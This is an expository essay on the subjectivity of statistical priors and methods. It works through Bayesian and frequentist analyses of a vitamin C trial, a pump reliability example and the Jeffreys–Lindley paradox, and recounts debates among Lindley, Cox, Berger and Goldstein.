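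Ramsey and Savage started from choices. They set out conditions that a sensible person's preferences should meet and deduced that anyone who meets them must act on probabilities. The conditions are meant to be hard to deny. For instance, if every patient is either old or young, someone who thinks the next patient is more likely to be an old woman than an old man, and more likely to be a young woman than a young man, should not think the patient is more likely to be a man than a woman.

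All these arguments concern how beliefs fit together. They cannot tell the commuter whether 0.4 is a good rate for rain.

### What the prior does to the vitamin C data

The multiplication rule can be applied in either order, so the probability of a hypothesis H together with the data equals both P(H) × P(data | H) and P(data) × P(H | data). Setting these equal and dividing by P(data) gives Bayes's theorem. A coherent person's prior and model therefore determine, before the trial, how probable H would be given each possible result. When the result arrives, the subjectivist adopts the corresponding probability as the new probability of H. Lindley's phrase "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior" means that this probability then becomes the starting point for analysing further data.

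The betting argument does not fully justify this last step. The commuter's second ticket tests the rates the commuter holds today, including the rate for a late train if it rains. It does not show that the commuter must still hold that rate tomorrow, after seeing the rain.

In the vitamin C trial, with its 13 wins in 17 pairs, Berger and Berry let each reader choose p₀, the top of the range of p under the alternative to H. With even odds on H at the start, Bayes's theorem reduces to

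P(H | data) = 0.018 / (0.018 + A)

where 0.018 is the probability of 13 wins under H and A is their average probability under the alternative:

A = 2380 × ∫ p¹³(1 − p)⁴ dp / (2p₀ − 1)

The integral runs from 1 − p₀ to p₀, and dividing by the width of that range turns it into an average.

| Largest expected value, p₀ | Average probability of 13 wins, A | Ratio of A to 0.018 | Posterior probability of H |
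|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.026 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.046 | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 3.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 3.7 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.056 | 3.1 | 0.25 |

With p₀ at 0.6, winning 76% of the pairs is surprising under the alternative too, so the result is only weak evidence against H. Raising p₀ to 0.8 or 0.9 includes the values around 0.76 that fit best. Raising it to 1 also adds more values that fit very badly, and the posterior probability of H rises again. Even a vague prior affects the conclusion here, because it makes the alternative predict the data less well.

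The prior clearly matters, but if H starts at even odds, no choice of p₀ takes its probability below 0.21. Berger and Berry add that the same limit holds for every prior on the alternative that is symmetrical about ½ and never rises as p moves away from ½. Readers who accept even odds and a prior of that shape can disagree about p₀ and still agree that the trial is at most mild evidence against H.

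### How a judgement about order becomes a model

The calculation treats p as an unknown probability, which should trouble a subjectivist. If probabilities are beliefs, it is unclear whose belief p is and how it could be unknown.

De Finetti answered this in 1931 with the idea of *exchangeability*. A person regards a series of results as exchangeable if its order carries no information, so that any two sequences with the same number of wins are equally probable for that person. The judgement mentions no unknown probability. But de Finetti proved that if someone would make it about a series of any length, their probability for a particular sequence of n results with k wins must have the form

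P(sequence) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is the coin-tossing model with a prior f attached. The quantity p is now the proportion of wins in the long run, and f describes the person's beliefs about it. A single judgement about order commits the person to having both a model and a prior, although it leaves the shape of f open.

The simplest f is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two wins in a row then have probability 1/3, as do two losses, and a win and a loss have probability 1/6 in either order. The order makes no difference, but the results are not independent, since the probability of a win is 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one win. After 13 wins in 17 it is 14/19, or about 0.74. Lindley criticises statisticians who call their observations independent and then use them to predict the next one. The observations are independent only given p. If they were unconditionally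 independent, the first 17 would give no information about the eighteenth.

Spiegelhalter finds it remarkable that someone who starts from a purely subjective judgement ends up acting as if objective chances drove the events. The theorem also helps to explain why frequentist methods have worked so well. According to Lindley, a frequentist who treats the pairs as repeated tosses in effect makes the same judgement about the data as a Bayesian who considers them exchangeable, and differs only in declining to supply f.

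Treating the order as irrelevant remains a judgement, and what a person knows can overturn it. Someone who learned that new staff took over after the tenth pair might well change their mind.

### Lindley on models and agreement

Lindley had spent fifty years in statistics and had moved from frequentism, through rule-based priors, to de Finetti's position. He sees statistics as the study of uncertainty and argues that probability should measure uncertainty about parameters as well as data. Once both have probabilities, inference is calculation. The probabilities are those of the *client*, the scientist or lawyer with the problem, and the statistician's job is to help the client express them and make them coherent.

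Lindley thinks the rest of a statistical model is just as personal as the prior, the part critics usually attack. Two statisticians who fit different models to the same data are expressing different beliefs about how the data arose. He suggests that this part of the model looks more objective than the prior because people usually share more information about the data than about the parameters, and shared information tends to bring opinions together. He sees a model as describing a relationship between a person and the world, and he calls it unsound to speak of "the true model", except perhaps when nearly everyone agrees on one.

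This would make the copper analyst's choice of a normal distribution a personal judgement, like a reader's choice of p₀. In the discussion printed with Lindley's paper, the mathematician John Kingman was inclined to agree. He wrote that he worried about the prior, but worried even more about models that statisticians of both schools take for granted.

Lindley explains scientific agreement in the same terms. Scientists begin with different probabilities, but their views usually converge as they update on the same growing body of data. In Lindley's words, "it is this consensus that is objective science". This convergence may not be reliable, particularly if the scientists do not share a model.

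Spiegelhalter draws a similar conclusion about models from a large trial. In RECOVERY, researchers randomly allocated more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 to usual care, with or without the steroid dexamethasone. Among patients on ventilators, the drug lowered the daily risk of death by 29% (p = 0.0001). The result saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The p-value is still a product of judgements, though reasonable ones, because it depends on assuming that patients' outcomes are independent and that everyone in a group has the same underlying chance of survival. Both assumptions are false, since hospitals and patients differ, but the effect was so strong that a more realistic model would hardly have changed the conclusion.

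He makes exceptions for dice, roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, which behave so regularly in the long run that people may reasonably talk of "the" probability. He leaves quantum physics aside. The statistician David Cox had argued against Lindley that the fractions in Mendel's laws describe something that was going on long before anyone investigated it. Lindley replied that he would call such quantities *chances* and keep "probability" for beliefs. Chances correspond to p in de Finetti's theorem, and a person can have beliefs about them, so there is less to disagree about than the slogan "probability does not exist" suggests.

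In his post *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), Gelman objects that Spiegelhalter singles out probability unfairly, because the same points could apply to almost any area of mathematics. This seems right, but it only slightly weakens Spiegelhalter's argument. An engineer who treats a beam as a perfectly straight line also makes an assumption that needs checking.

### Private belief and public evidence

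Many scientists can accept this account of belief and still object that they did not ask for anyone's beliefs. In the printed discussion, Michael Healy wondered whether scientists were now to preface their conclusions with "In our opinion". Cox asked why he should be interested in someone else's prior, or why anyone else should be interested in his. He was then helping to write a report on whether mobile telephones damaged health. He could work out roughly what his own probability was, but he wanted to know what it *ought* to be, and he thought his own probability was of no interest to others unless it rested on explicit information.

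Cox and the philosopher Deborah Mayo later argued that a theory of personal belief is not designed to extract "evidence of a public and objective kind". Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, quotes this and finds the same view in the writings of the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Stephen Senn. He also quotes the medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé, who feared that claims too weak to pass as evidence would get in through the "back door" as priors.

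Peter Armitage offered Lindley the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who wrongly suspected air pollution more than smoking when they began their first study of lung cancer, published in 1950. Armitage saw no purpose in expressing that suspicion as a probability and combining it with the results, because readers wanted to know what the study had found.

One way to meet this objection is to publish the likelihood and let readers add their own priors, as several of Lindley's critics wanted. This works well for the 17 pairs, where p is the only unknown. Most studies have other unknowns that are of no interest in themselves, such as how much patients vary. To get a likelihood for the parameter of interest, the analyst has to remove the others, and the Bayesian does this by averaging over them with a prior. Lindley counted at least a dozen rival ways of removing them without a prior,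 and took the number as a sign that none was satisfactory.

He also argued that public evidence can still overstate how certain a result is. Physicists have repeatedly measured constants such as the strength of gravity and attached margins of error, but later estimates have usually fallen outside the earlier margins. Those margins reflected how much repeated readings varied, so they missed any bias shared by all the readings, such as that of an instrument that always reads slightly high. Allowing for bias requires a judgement about how large it might be. Cox agreed that many published margins are too narrow, but denied that frequentists generally ignore bias.

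Sprenger defends subjective Bayesianism on different grounds. He argues mainly that objectivity in science consists largely in being open to criticism, and that a stated prior gives critics something definite to criticize. He does not rely on opinions converging, because the convergence theorems set no limit on how long this takes. He also thinks it is not enough to report the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's average probabilities under two hypotheses, because it still depends on how the prior is spread. In the vitamin C table, for example, it ranges from 1.4 to 3.7.

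His example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence that people can sense the future. In one experiment, participants said which of two pictures they preferred, and a computer then chose one at random as the "target". Participants preferred the future target more often than chance would predict. Eight of Bem's nine experiments gave p-values below 0.05.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed Bem's precognition data with a wide prior that put half its probability on effects larger than one standard deviation. Bem and two colleagues replied that nobody expects effects that large in this field, because they would have left no controversy. They proposed a prior with 90% of its probability on effects smaller than half a standard deviation. This change moved three of the nine experiments from favouring chance to favouring precognition. In the fourth experiment,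 for example, the Bayes factor for precognition rose from 0.58 to 1.76. Wagenmakers's group had already tried priors of many different widths in an appendix to their reanalysis, and only one experiment consistently supported precognition.

The two sides did not reach agreement, but they could say exactly where they disagreed, which was over how large effects in psychology usually are, whether experiments on precognition should be judged by the same standard, and whether one may multiply the Bayes factors from separate experiments. Sprenger finds it hard to imagine such a productive argument in frequentist terms. That is probably too strong, since he also notes that planning a frequentist experiment requires a judgement about plausible effect sizes, which critics can also dispute. The Bayesian's advantage is that nobody can start the calculation without writing down a prior. This answers Moyé's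 worry about the back door better than it answers Cox's objection, because Cox could inspect a stranger's prior in full and still have no reason to share it.

### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The theory is also hard to apply. Few clients arrive with a coherent set of probabilities, and an analysis with many parameters requires beliefs about how all of them are related. Lindley conceded most of this. He wrote that statisticians were "woefully ignorant" about how to assess probabilities, and that some evidence suggested people are overconfident when they try. He considered assessing probabilities the most important research topic in the field.

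He did not think it refuted the theory, which describes how scientists would wish to reason if they knew how. Being unable to measure the distance to the moon does not mean that there is no such distance. The analogy is only partly convincing, because the moon is at some distance whether or not anyone measures it, and it is less obvious that a client has an exact degree of belief to measure.

Coherence can help people assess probabilities. Lindley gives an example with four probabilities, which could describe a medical test. The test is positive for 0.7 of people with an illness and 0.4 of people without it. A doctor puts the probability of illness at 0.5 after a positive test and 0.3 after a negative one. All four numbers sound plausible, but the first three imply that the probability of illness was 0.36 before the test, and is therefore 0.22 after a negative result rather than 0.3. The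 doctor has to change at least one of the four, and may learn something about the reasons behind them when deciding which.

Even experts need this kind of check. In the printed discussion, Philip Dawid describes a murder in which the culprit left blood at the scene. A suspect's DNA matches the blood, and the probability that an innocent person would match is one in a million. The police found the suspect by searching a database of 10,000 people, in which nobody else matched. The defence argues that the search gave 10,000 chances of a coincidence, so the relevant probability is about one in a hundred and the evidence is much weaker than if the police had tested only this suspect. The prosecution replies that the search cleared 9,999 other people, which makes the evidence slightly stronger.

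Dawid leaves readers to decide between the prosecution and the defence, but hints that they should imagine a database of the whole population. A single match would then identify the murderer for certain, yet the defence's reasoning would make the evidence weaker than ever, so the prosecution is right. Lindley admitted that the example had caused him "much anguish" when he first came across it in the 1970s.

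Peter Walley proposed a less demanding theory, in which a person states a lower and an upper probability for each event. Someone might buy the £10 rain ticket for up to £3, sell it for no less than £5, and refuse to trade at prices in between. This seems closer to how cautious people behave, and it drops the sure-loss argument's assumption that a person has one price for both buying and selling. Lindley thought the extra complication unnecessary because, he said, a single probability already contains a measure of its own precision. De Finetti's theorem shows how this could be so. Two people may both give the next win a probability of ½, but after a single win the one with little experience might raise it to 2/3 while the other barely changes it.

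### Twenty 0s, twenty 1s and ten 0s

Gelman and Hennig raise a problem that more careful assessment may not solve. Suppose a person judges a series of 0s and 1s to be exchangeable, and then sees twenty 0s, then twenty 1s, then ten more 0s. Almost anyone would conclude that the order matters. But if the person is coherent, they gave every arrangement of thirty 0s and twenty 1s the same probability, so this arrangement cannot count against their belief in exchangeability. With a uniform prior, they must give the next result a probability of 21/52, or about 0.40, of being a 1, even though the last ten results were all 0.

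The standard reply is that the person should have begun with a larger model. Suppose the person had given a probability of one in a million to a "sticky" process, in which each result repeats the previous one with some fixed but unknown probability. If the prior for that unknown is also spread evenly, the observed sequence is about 20 billion times as probable under the sticky process as under exchangeability, so the final odds are about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the sticky process. In line with this reply, Lindley recommends the largest model the computer can handle, and quotes Savage's remark that a model should be as big as an elephant.

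It works for patterns that somebody thought of beforehand. Cox pointed out that a person can hold back a little probability for the unexpected, but may have no idea what form it will take, and so can't calculate how well it fits the data. Lindley gives a more relaxed account of what analysts do. When they notice a few long runs, they ask whether the results might depend on one another, and then consider how probable they would have thought that without the data. If the 1s turned up only at prime-numbered positions, he says, they would find no reason for it and accept that something extraordinary had happened.

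Gronau and Wagenmakers, in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, answer a related charge from Gelman and Hennig, that data cannot show a subjective prior to be wrong. They use an experiment by Emily Rosa, a nine-year-old who tested whether practitioners of "therapeutic touch" could feel which of their hands was near hers. The practitioners were right in 70 of 150 attempts. Three imaginary believers state priors for the success rate, and each prior predicts the results less well than pure guessing does. The cautious believer's prior, which puts the rate just above one half, still predicts the results five times as well as the optimist's, which puts it at about three-quarters. So data can rank priors if somebody proposes several. But all of these priors treat the 150 attempts as exchangeable, so comparing them could not have shown whether the order mattered.

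Hill (1989), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, is more willing to break the rules. A passer-by sees a bank's thermometer reading 25 degrees Fahrenheit on a mild December day. Five hours later the air is noticeably cooler but the thermometer still reads 25, and it first occurs to the passer-by that it may be stuck. Hill would let the passer-by ask how often thermometers stick, settle on a probability of perhaps 0.03, and apply Bayes's theorem as if that probability had been assigned from the start.

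Most people would do the same, and here they could probably keep what they had just seen from influencing the 0.03. That would be harder with a hypothesis nobody had experience of. Hill admits that his procedure violates the classical version of Bayes's theorem but thinks it is sensible. He remarks that people seldom use the theorem to revise their opinions in everyday life.

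## Attempts to take personal judgement out of the prior

Cox saw no use for a stranger's prior, and many scientists feel the same. One response is to keep Bayes's theorem but choose the prior by a published rule, so that everyone who accepts the rule and the model reaches the same posterior. Statisticians call this *objective Bayesian* analysis. It is much older than the subjective kind. Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace both used such a rule more than a century before de Finetti and Savage.

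### Equal probabilities, but on which scale?

Laplace gave every possibility the same probability unless he had a reason to favour one. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this the *principle of indifference*, as the review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) recounts. In the finite version given by *The Bayesian Way* (2025), K outcomes that differ only in their labels each have probability 1/K. This is a reasonable rule for the faces of a die.

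Laplace's rule is less clear for a quantity that can take any value in a range. Suppose an engineer tests a new pump 10 times and it never fails. Let p be the probability that it fails in a trial. The obvious extension of Laplace's rule is a uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 1. But the engineer might care about the probability of two failures in a row, p², and someone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either. A uniform prior on p gives probability ½ to p being below ½, while a uniform prior on p² gives it only ¼, because p is below ½ exactly when p² is below ¼.

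The same thing happens with the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians often prefer to p because they can take any value, positive or negative. A uniform prior on p looks neutral, but it strongly favours log-odds near 0, giving them a probability of 0.23 of lying between 0 and 1 and only 0.03 of lying between 3 and 4.

A prior spread evenly over the log-odds instead gives p a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). This density rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. Improper priors are common because multiplying one by the likelihood often gives a valid posterior. But the pump had no failures, so the area near p = 0 is still infinite after the multiplication, and the engineer gets no posterior.

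### Jeffreys's invariant prior

In 1946 the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same beliefs whichever scale the analyst uses. For a parameter θ and a model f(x | θ), it is

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[(d log f(x | θ) / dθ)²]

Here ∝ means "proportional to" and E means the average over the data the model could produce. The *Fisher information*, I(θ), is large where a small change in θ makes a big difference to the probabilities of the data. Moving from θ to another scale φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², and its square root by |dθ/dφ|. Re-expressing any probability density on the new scale multiplies it by the same factor, so the prior is the same whichever scale one starts from.

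In a single trial of the pump, the derivative is 1/p if the pump fails and −1/(1 − p) if it works. Averaging the squares gives

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p))

Jeffreys's prior for p is therefore proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It rises as p approaches 0 or 1, but slowly enough that the area under the curve is finite.

| Prior | Prior probability that p is below 0.1 | Posterior mean of p, no failures in 10 | Posterior mean of p, 300 failures in 1,000 |
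|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in p | 0.10 | 1/12, or 0.083 | 0.3004 |
| Jeffreys | 0.20 | 1/22, or 0.045 | 0.3002 |
| Uniform in log-odds | undefined | no posterior | 0.3000 |

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the real trials, and Jeffreys's prior has the same effect as adding half of each. The two differ by exactly one imaginary trial, which fits Jeffreys's view that an ordinary change of prior matters about as much as one extra observation. With 300 failures in 1,000 trials, the choice between them barely changes the estimated failure rate. With no failures in 10 trials, switching from the uniform prior to Jeffreys's nearly halves the estimate, and a company installing 1,000 pumps would plan for 45 failures instead of 83.

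Jeffreys did not always follow his own rule. In *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) work through a case with many unknown averages and one shared variance, as when a laboratory takes two readings from each of many patients. The rule's estimate of the variance is about half the true value, however many patients the laboratory adds. Jeffreys noticed this and used a different prior for such problems. He may well have been right, but he did so because the rule gave a bad answer, and it took judgement to recognize that the answer was bad.

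Lindley raised a different objection in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009). The prior depends on the plan for the experiment, because I(θ) averages over data that might have occurred. Suppose one of the 10 trials had been a failure. If the engineer had planned 10 trials, the posterior mean would be 0.136. If the engineer had planned to stop at the first failure, and it came on the tenth trial, the prior would be different and the posterior mean would be 0.095. The likelihood is p(1 − p)⁹ in both cases, up to a constant. Lindley thought that ignorance about a pump should not depend on how someone planned to test it, and he blamed the error on Jeffreys's search for objectivity.

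### Maximum entropy and reference priors

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes wanted a rule that could also make use of partial knowledge, such as an average. He measured how noncommittal a set of probabilities is by its *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and chose the probabilities with the largest entropy among those that fit the known facts. If the analyst knows only the list of outcomes, this gives Laplace's equal probabilities. In Jaynes's best-known example, the average of many throws of a die is 4.5 rather than 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives the faces from one to six the probabilities 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35.

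Maximizing entropy works well for a list of separate possibilities, but for a continuous quantity the entropy sum becomes an integral whose value depends on the scale. Maximizing the entropy of p gives a prior uniform in p, whereas maximizing the entropy of p² gives one uniform in p². The analyst therefore still faces the original problem of deciding which scale counts as neutral, and has to do so before applying the method.

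*Reference priors*, which the Spanish statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979, start from what an experiment could teach. The gain from an experiment is the average, over the data it might produce, of

∫ posterior(θ) × log[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ

which measures how far the posterior moves from the prior. The reference prior is, roughly, the one that makes this gain as large as possible when the experiment goes on indefinitely. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, call the resulting inferences objective in the sense that they depend only on the assumed model and the data.

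With one parameter, the reference prior is usually the same as Jeffreys's prior. With several, the analyst names the parameter of interest and the method treats the others separately, which avoids the halved variance in the laboratory example. The drawback is that the prior depends on the question. An analyst who wants the mean of a normal distribution gets a different prior from one who wants the mean divided by the standard deviation, even if both have the same data and model. There was still no settled answer for analysts who want several quantities at once when *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) appeared. It prefers reference priors to the alternatives and calls this preference "a subjective judgment".

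### Why testing is harder

The rules disagreed noticeably about the pump's failure rate only when data were scarce, but in tests of a precise hypothesis, more data can make the disagreement worse.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and their average is 0.0196. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is exactly 0. The usual test statistic is z = √n × average = 1.96, which gives a p-value of 0.05. A Bayesian also needs a prior for the mean under the alternative, and a common choice is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of the null, as given by Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, is then

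√(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

If τ is 1, the same as the standard deviation of a single observation, the first factor is about 100 and the second about 0.147, so the data favour the null by about 15 to 1. If τ is 10, the first factor is about 1,000 and the data favour the null by about 146 to 1.

The null gives the data only 0.147 times the probability that the best-fitting mean would give them. But the alternative spreads its probability over effects mostly between −2 and 2, and very few of those are close enough to 0.0196 to give the data any appreciable probability. Making the prior ten times wider leaves about a tenth as much probability near 0.0196. The same change makes no practical difference to the estimate of the mean, which is 0.0196 under both priors if the alternative is assumed. A very wide prior is therefore a fairly safe way to express ignorance in estimation but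 a disastrous one in testing, because as τ grows without limit, the test comes to favour the null whatever the data are.

Lindley published the conflict between Bayes factors and p-values in 1957 and later pointed out that Jeffreys had described it in 1939, so it became known as the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. If z stays at 1.96 while the sample grows, the p-value stays at 0.05 but the Bayes factor in favour of the null rises without limit. Both results can be correct, because the p-value concerns only the null, while the Bayes factor compares the null with a particular rival, and a vague rival may predict the data even worse. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that many commentators nevertheless concluded that one school or the other must be wrong. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) proposes a prior that expresses indifference to the sample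 size, which removes the dependence on n, but presents this as only a partial remedy.

Lovric proves that whenever z is above 1 or below −1, there is a prior width at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring one hypothesis to favouring the other. For the 10,000 observations, the switch comes at a τ of about 0.064. Below that the data favour the alternative, though never by much more than 2 to 1. Lovric's main example has 50 observations and z = 2. A prior with τ = 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, slightly against the null, and one with τ = 1.5 gives 1.47, slightly in its favour. Calling these "opposite conclusions" overstates the difference, since both analysts should say that the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses. The example with 5,000 observations is more worrying, because the Bayes factor goes from 0.62 to 20.7 as τ goes from 0.05 to 2.

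Choosing among many models brings back Laplace's problem in another form. Suppose two variables might each affect an outcome. There are four models: neither variable, the first alone, the second alone, and both. If the models are equally probable, each has probability ¼. Jeffreys preferred to give each *number* of variables (zero, one or two) equal probability, which gives ⅓ to neither, ⅓ to both, and ⅙ to each variable alone.

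Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, show how much the choice of prior can matter. If a million genes might influence a disease, equal probabilities for all the models imply near-certainty that about half a million do. In a study of 4,088 genes, that prior left most genes with a probability of around 0.5 of being relevant, while Jeffreys's version picked out one gene and clearly ruled out nearly all the rest. But Jeffreys's version worked badly in a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible causes, where the most probable model included all 47. The three statisticians compared eight priors but found none they could recommend to everybody. Their advice depends on how heavily the user wants to penalize large models, and on whether the extra variables are serious candidates or "junk".

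### Berger and Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* printed a debate about attempts to take personal judgement out of the prior. James Berger, Berry's co-author on the vitamin C example, argued for them in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, and Michael Goldstein argued against them in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*.

Much of Berger's case is practical. He once worked on a model of cars' fuel economy with roughly 3,000 parameters. The team had almost no data for some of these, so it asked engineers for their priors. This was slow and expensive, and different engineers' priors hardly ever overlapped. The team used objective priors for most of the parameters and spent the experts' time on improving the model instead.

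Berger also described how a psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, wanted a 95% interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test is ill. That probability depends on three unknown rates: how common the illness is, and how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Berger suggested drawing random values of the three rates from their posteriors under Jeffreys's priors, calculating the probability of illness, repeating this 10,000 times and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Mossman had it running on a spreadsheet within hours. A good 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. In simulations with each rate estimated from 20 people, the new method missed 2.8% and 2.4% of the time in one setting, while a standard method missed 0.04% and 4.4%. Berger said his method did better than all three older methods, though in another setting two of them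 came slightly closer to the target. Still, a rule that needs no expert opinion and has error rates this good is useful to frequentists as well as Bayesians.

Berger agreed that no statistical analysis is truly objective, and that choices such as the model usually affect the answer much more than the priors on its parameters do. He left those choices out of the debate, mainly because scientists traditionally do. He still used the word "objective" for priors because none of the alternatives, such as "default" or "reference", would "carry the same weight outside of statistics". He argued that scientists come to statisticians for objective validation, and that regulators want at least the appearance of it.

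He also thought statisticians could not achieve the single coherent objective method for all problems that Jeffreys and Jaynes had hoped for. They could often find a best objective prior for a particular, well-defined problem, but he expected that for most testing and model choice they would have to settle for a convention, a default that the profession formally agrees to use.

Goldstein was happy to use such priors as a convenience, but in his rejoinder, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), he objected to calling the resulting analyses "objective". People outside statistics take an "objective" result to be one that the evidence would force any reasonable person to accept. Goldstein would use the word in that sense, for an analysis whose data are strong enough that every reasonable prior leads to roughly the same conclusion. He compared using it merely because nobody's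 opinion went into the prior to advertising a money-back guarantee, then telling customers that there is no refund but the phrase carries a lot of weight. He suggested "formal Bayes" instead.

Goldstein also thought that leaving out knowledge could be dangerous. Suppose that similar drugs have had serious side effects, and a careful subjective analysis suggests that a new drug will too. An analysis that ignores the other drugs might suggest that the new one is safe. Goldstein doubted that a regulator would license the drug just because the method does well on average.

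In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger replied that science needs to keep opinions apart from "what the data says". If someone claims to have extrasensory perception, the statistician should report the Bayes factor, and readers can supply their own probability that it exists. He admitted that the separation is never complete, because the Bayes factor depends on the prior for the size of the effect, and he again relied on conventional choices. This is a large admission, since the Jeffreys–Lindley example shows how much that prior can affect the Bayes factor.

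Another participant, Joseph Kadane, argued in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (2006) that claiming objectivity lets analysts avoid justifying their assumptions, whereas anyone who calls a prior personal has to persuade readers that it is reasonable. Berger answered that readers can seldom check such arguments, because a report cannot reproduce the long conversations behind an expert's prior. Readers mostly have to trust the analyst, but they can quickly tell whether someone has used a well-studied default. Both points seem right. Kadane's is stronger for a prior on the main quantity of interest, and Berger's for the hundreds of minor parameters in a large model.

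The two sides were closer in practice than their labels suggest. Berger called himself "a complete subjective Bayesian" in his philosophy of reasoning. Kass (2006) wrote in *Kinds of Bayesians* that he and Goldstein would very probably reach similar conclusions from the same data.

### What an agreed prior can supply

A conventional prior is objective in the sense that a fixed rule produced it. It can also guard against personal bias, but only if the profession agrees on one rule or the analyst commits to one before seeing the results. *Possibilistic inferential models* finds no consensus on which default priors are right, if any are. Berger had remarked that inventing new criteria for the best objective prior was a popular pastime, and *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) has since proposed another such criterion.

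Some analysts respond by using several rules. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses a uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior and a reference prior to try to let the data dominate. This is a good check if the analyst reports all the results. An analyst who reports only the most welcome one is choosing an answer by preference, as Yates's customer did.

A convention for choosing the prior makes people agree on the calculation, but agreement on the conclusion has to come from the data, as Goldstein said. With 300 failures in 1,000 trials, all three priors in the table put the failure rate at 0.300, and it would be pedantic not to call that objective. With no failures in 10 trials, an engineer who has seen dozens of similar pumps may have good reason to reject both 1/12 and 1/22, and the fact that a rule produced those estimates doesn't make the engineer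 wrong.

No convention makes a prior objective, in the sense of being independent of what anyone thinks. Agreeing on the width of a prior can decide which hypothesis the data favour, whereas agreeing to measure in metres does not change the length of a table. Two popular software packages for Bayesian tests use a prior with longer tails than the normal and a default width of about 0.707, though nothing about the subject under study makes that the right width. On Lovric's 50 observations this default gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, so a slightly narrower one would have favoured the alternative and a slightly wider one the null.

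An agreed width is still a useful starting point if the analyst reports the results for other widths beside it. In the example with 10,000 observations, a reader would then see that the data favour the null by 15 to 1 when τ is 1, but favour the alternative by about 2 to 1 for someone who expected effects of around 0.02.

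## Judgement inside significance tests and other frequentist methods

Many scientists consider frequentist tests objective because they need no prior. Berger and Berry argued that this objectivity is an illusion. They said that a p-value depends on the investigator's plans for the trial, and that few researchers realize this.

### One result and three p-values

In the vitamin C trial, 13 wins in 17 pairs gave a p-value of 0.049, assuming the investigator planned to treat exactly 17 pairs. If the plan had instead been to continue until each treatment had won at least four pairs, and the placebo's fourth win had come in the 17th pair, the same 13 and 4 would give a p-value of 0.021.

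A p-value is the probability of a whole set of possible results, and the plan determines what could have happened. If every trial has 17 pairs, the extreme results are the lopsided ones. If every trial runs until both treatments have four wins, it may end after 8 pairs or after 80, and the extreme results are the long trials, because a trial can only last a long time if one treatment keeps winning. It lasts 17 pairs or more whenever one treatment still has three wins or fewer after 16 pairs. Sixteen fair tosses can fall in 65,536 sequences, so

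p-value = 2 × (560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.021

The numbers in the bracket are the counts of sequences with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins for the placebo, and the doubling adds the same counts for vitamin C.

Berger and Berry also describe a two-stage plan. The investigator stops after 17 pairs if either treatment did better in at least 13 of them, and otherwise treats 27 more pairs.

| Plan | Results at least as extreme | p-value |
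|---|---|---|
| Treat 17 pairs | 13 or more wins for either treatment | 0.049 |
| Continue until each treatment has four wins | The trial lasts 17 pairs or more | 0.021 |
| Treat 17 pairs, then 27 more if the result is unclear | 13 or more wins for either treatment in the first 17 pairs or, failing that, 29 or more in all 44 | 0.085 |

When vitamin C wins 13 of the first 17 pairs, the two-stage trial ends and the other 27 pairs are not treated. The p-value is still above 0.05 because the plan allowed for treating them. If the investigator had planned enough further stages, the same 17 results could have a p-value close to 1.

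Someone who watched the entire trial might not know which plan the investigator had in mind. Perhaps the trial ended because the money ran out or the investigator had an appointment. Berger and Berry point out that nobody could calculate a p-value if the investigator died after reporting the results but before explaining the plan.

### The likelihood principle

The likelihood explains why many statisticians find this absurd. With a fixed total of 17 pairs, the probability of the observed result is 2380 × p¹³ × (1 − p)⁴. If the trial continues until both treatments have four wins, the last pair must be a win for the placebo. The other three placebo wins can fall anywhere among the first 16 pairs, so the probability is 560 × p¹³ × (1 − p)⁴. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so p = 0.76 fits the data twelve times as well as p = ½ under either plan.

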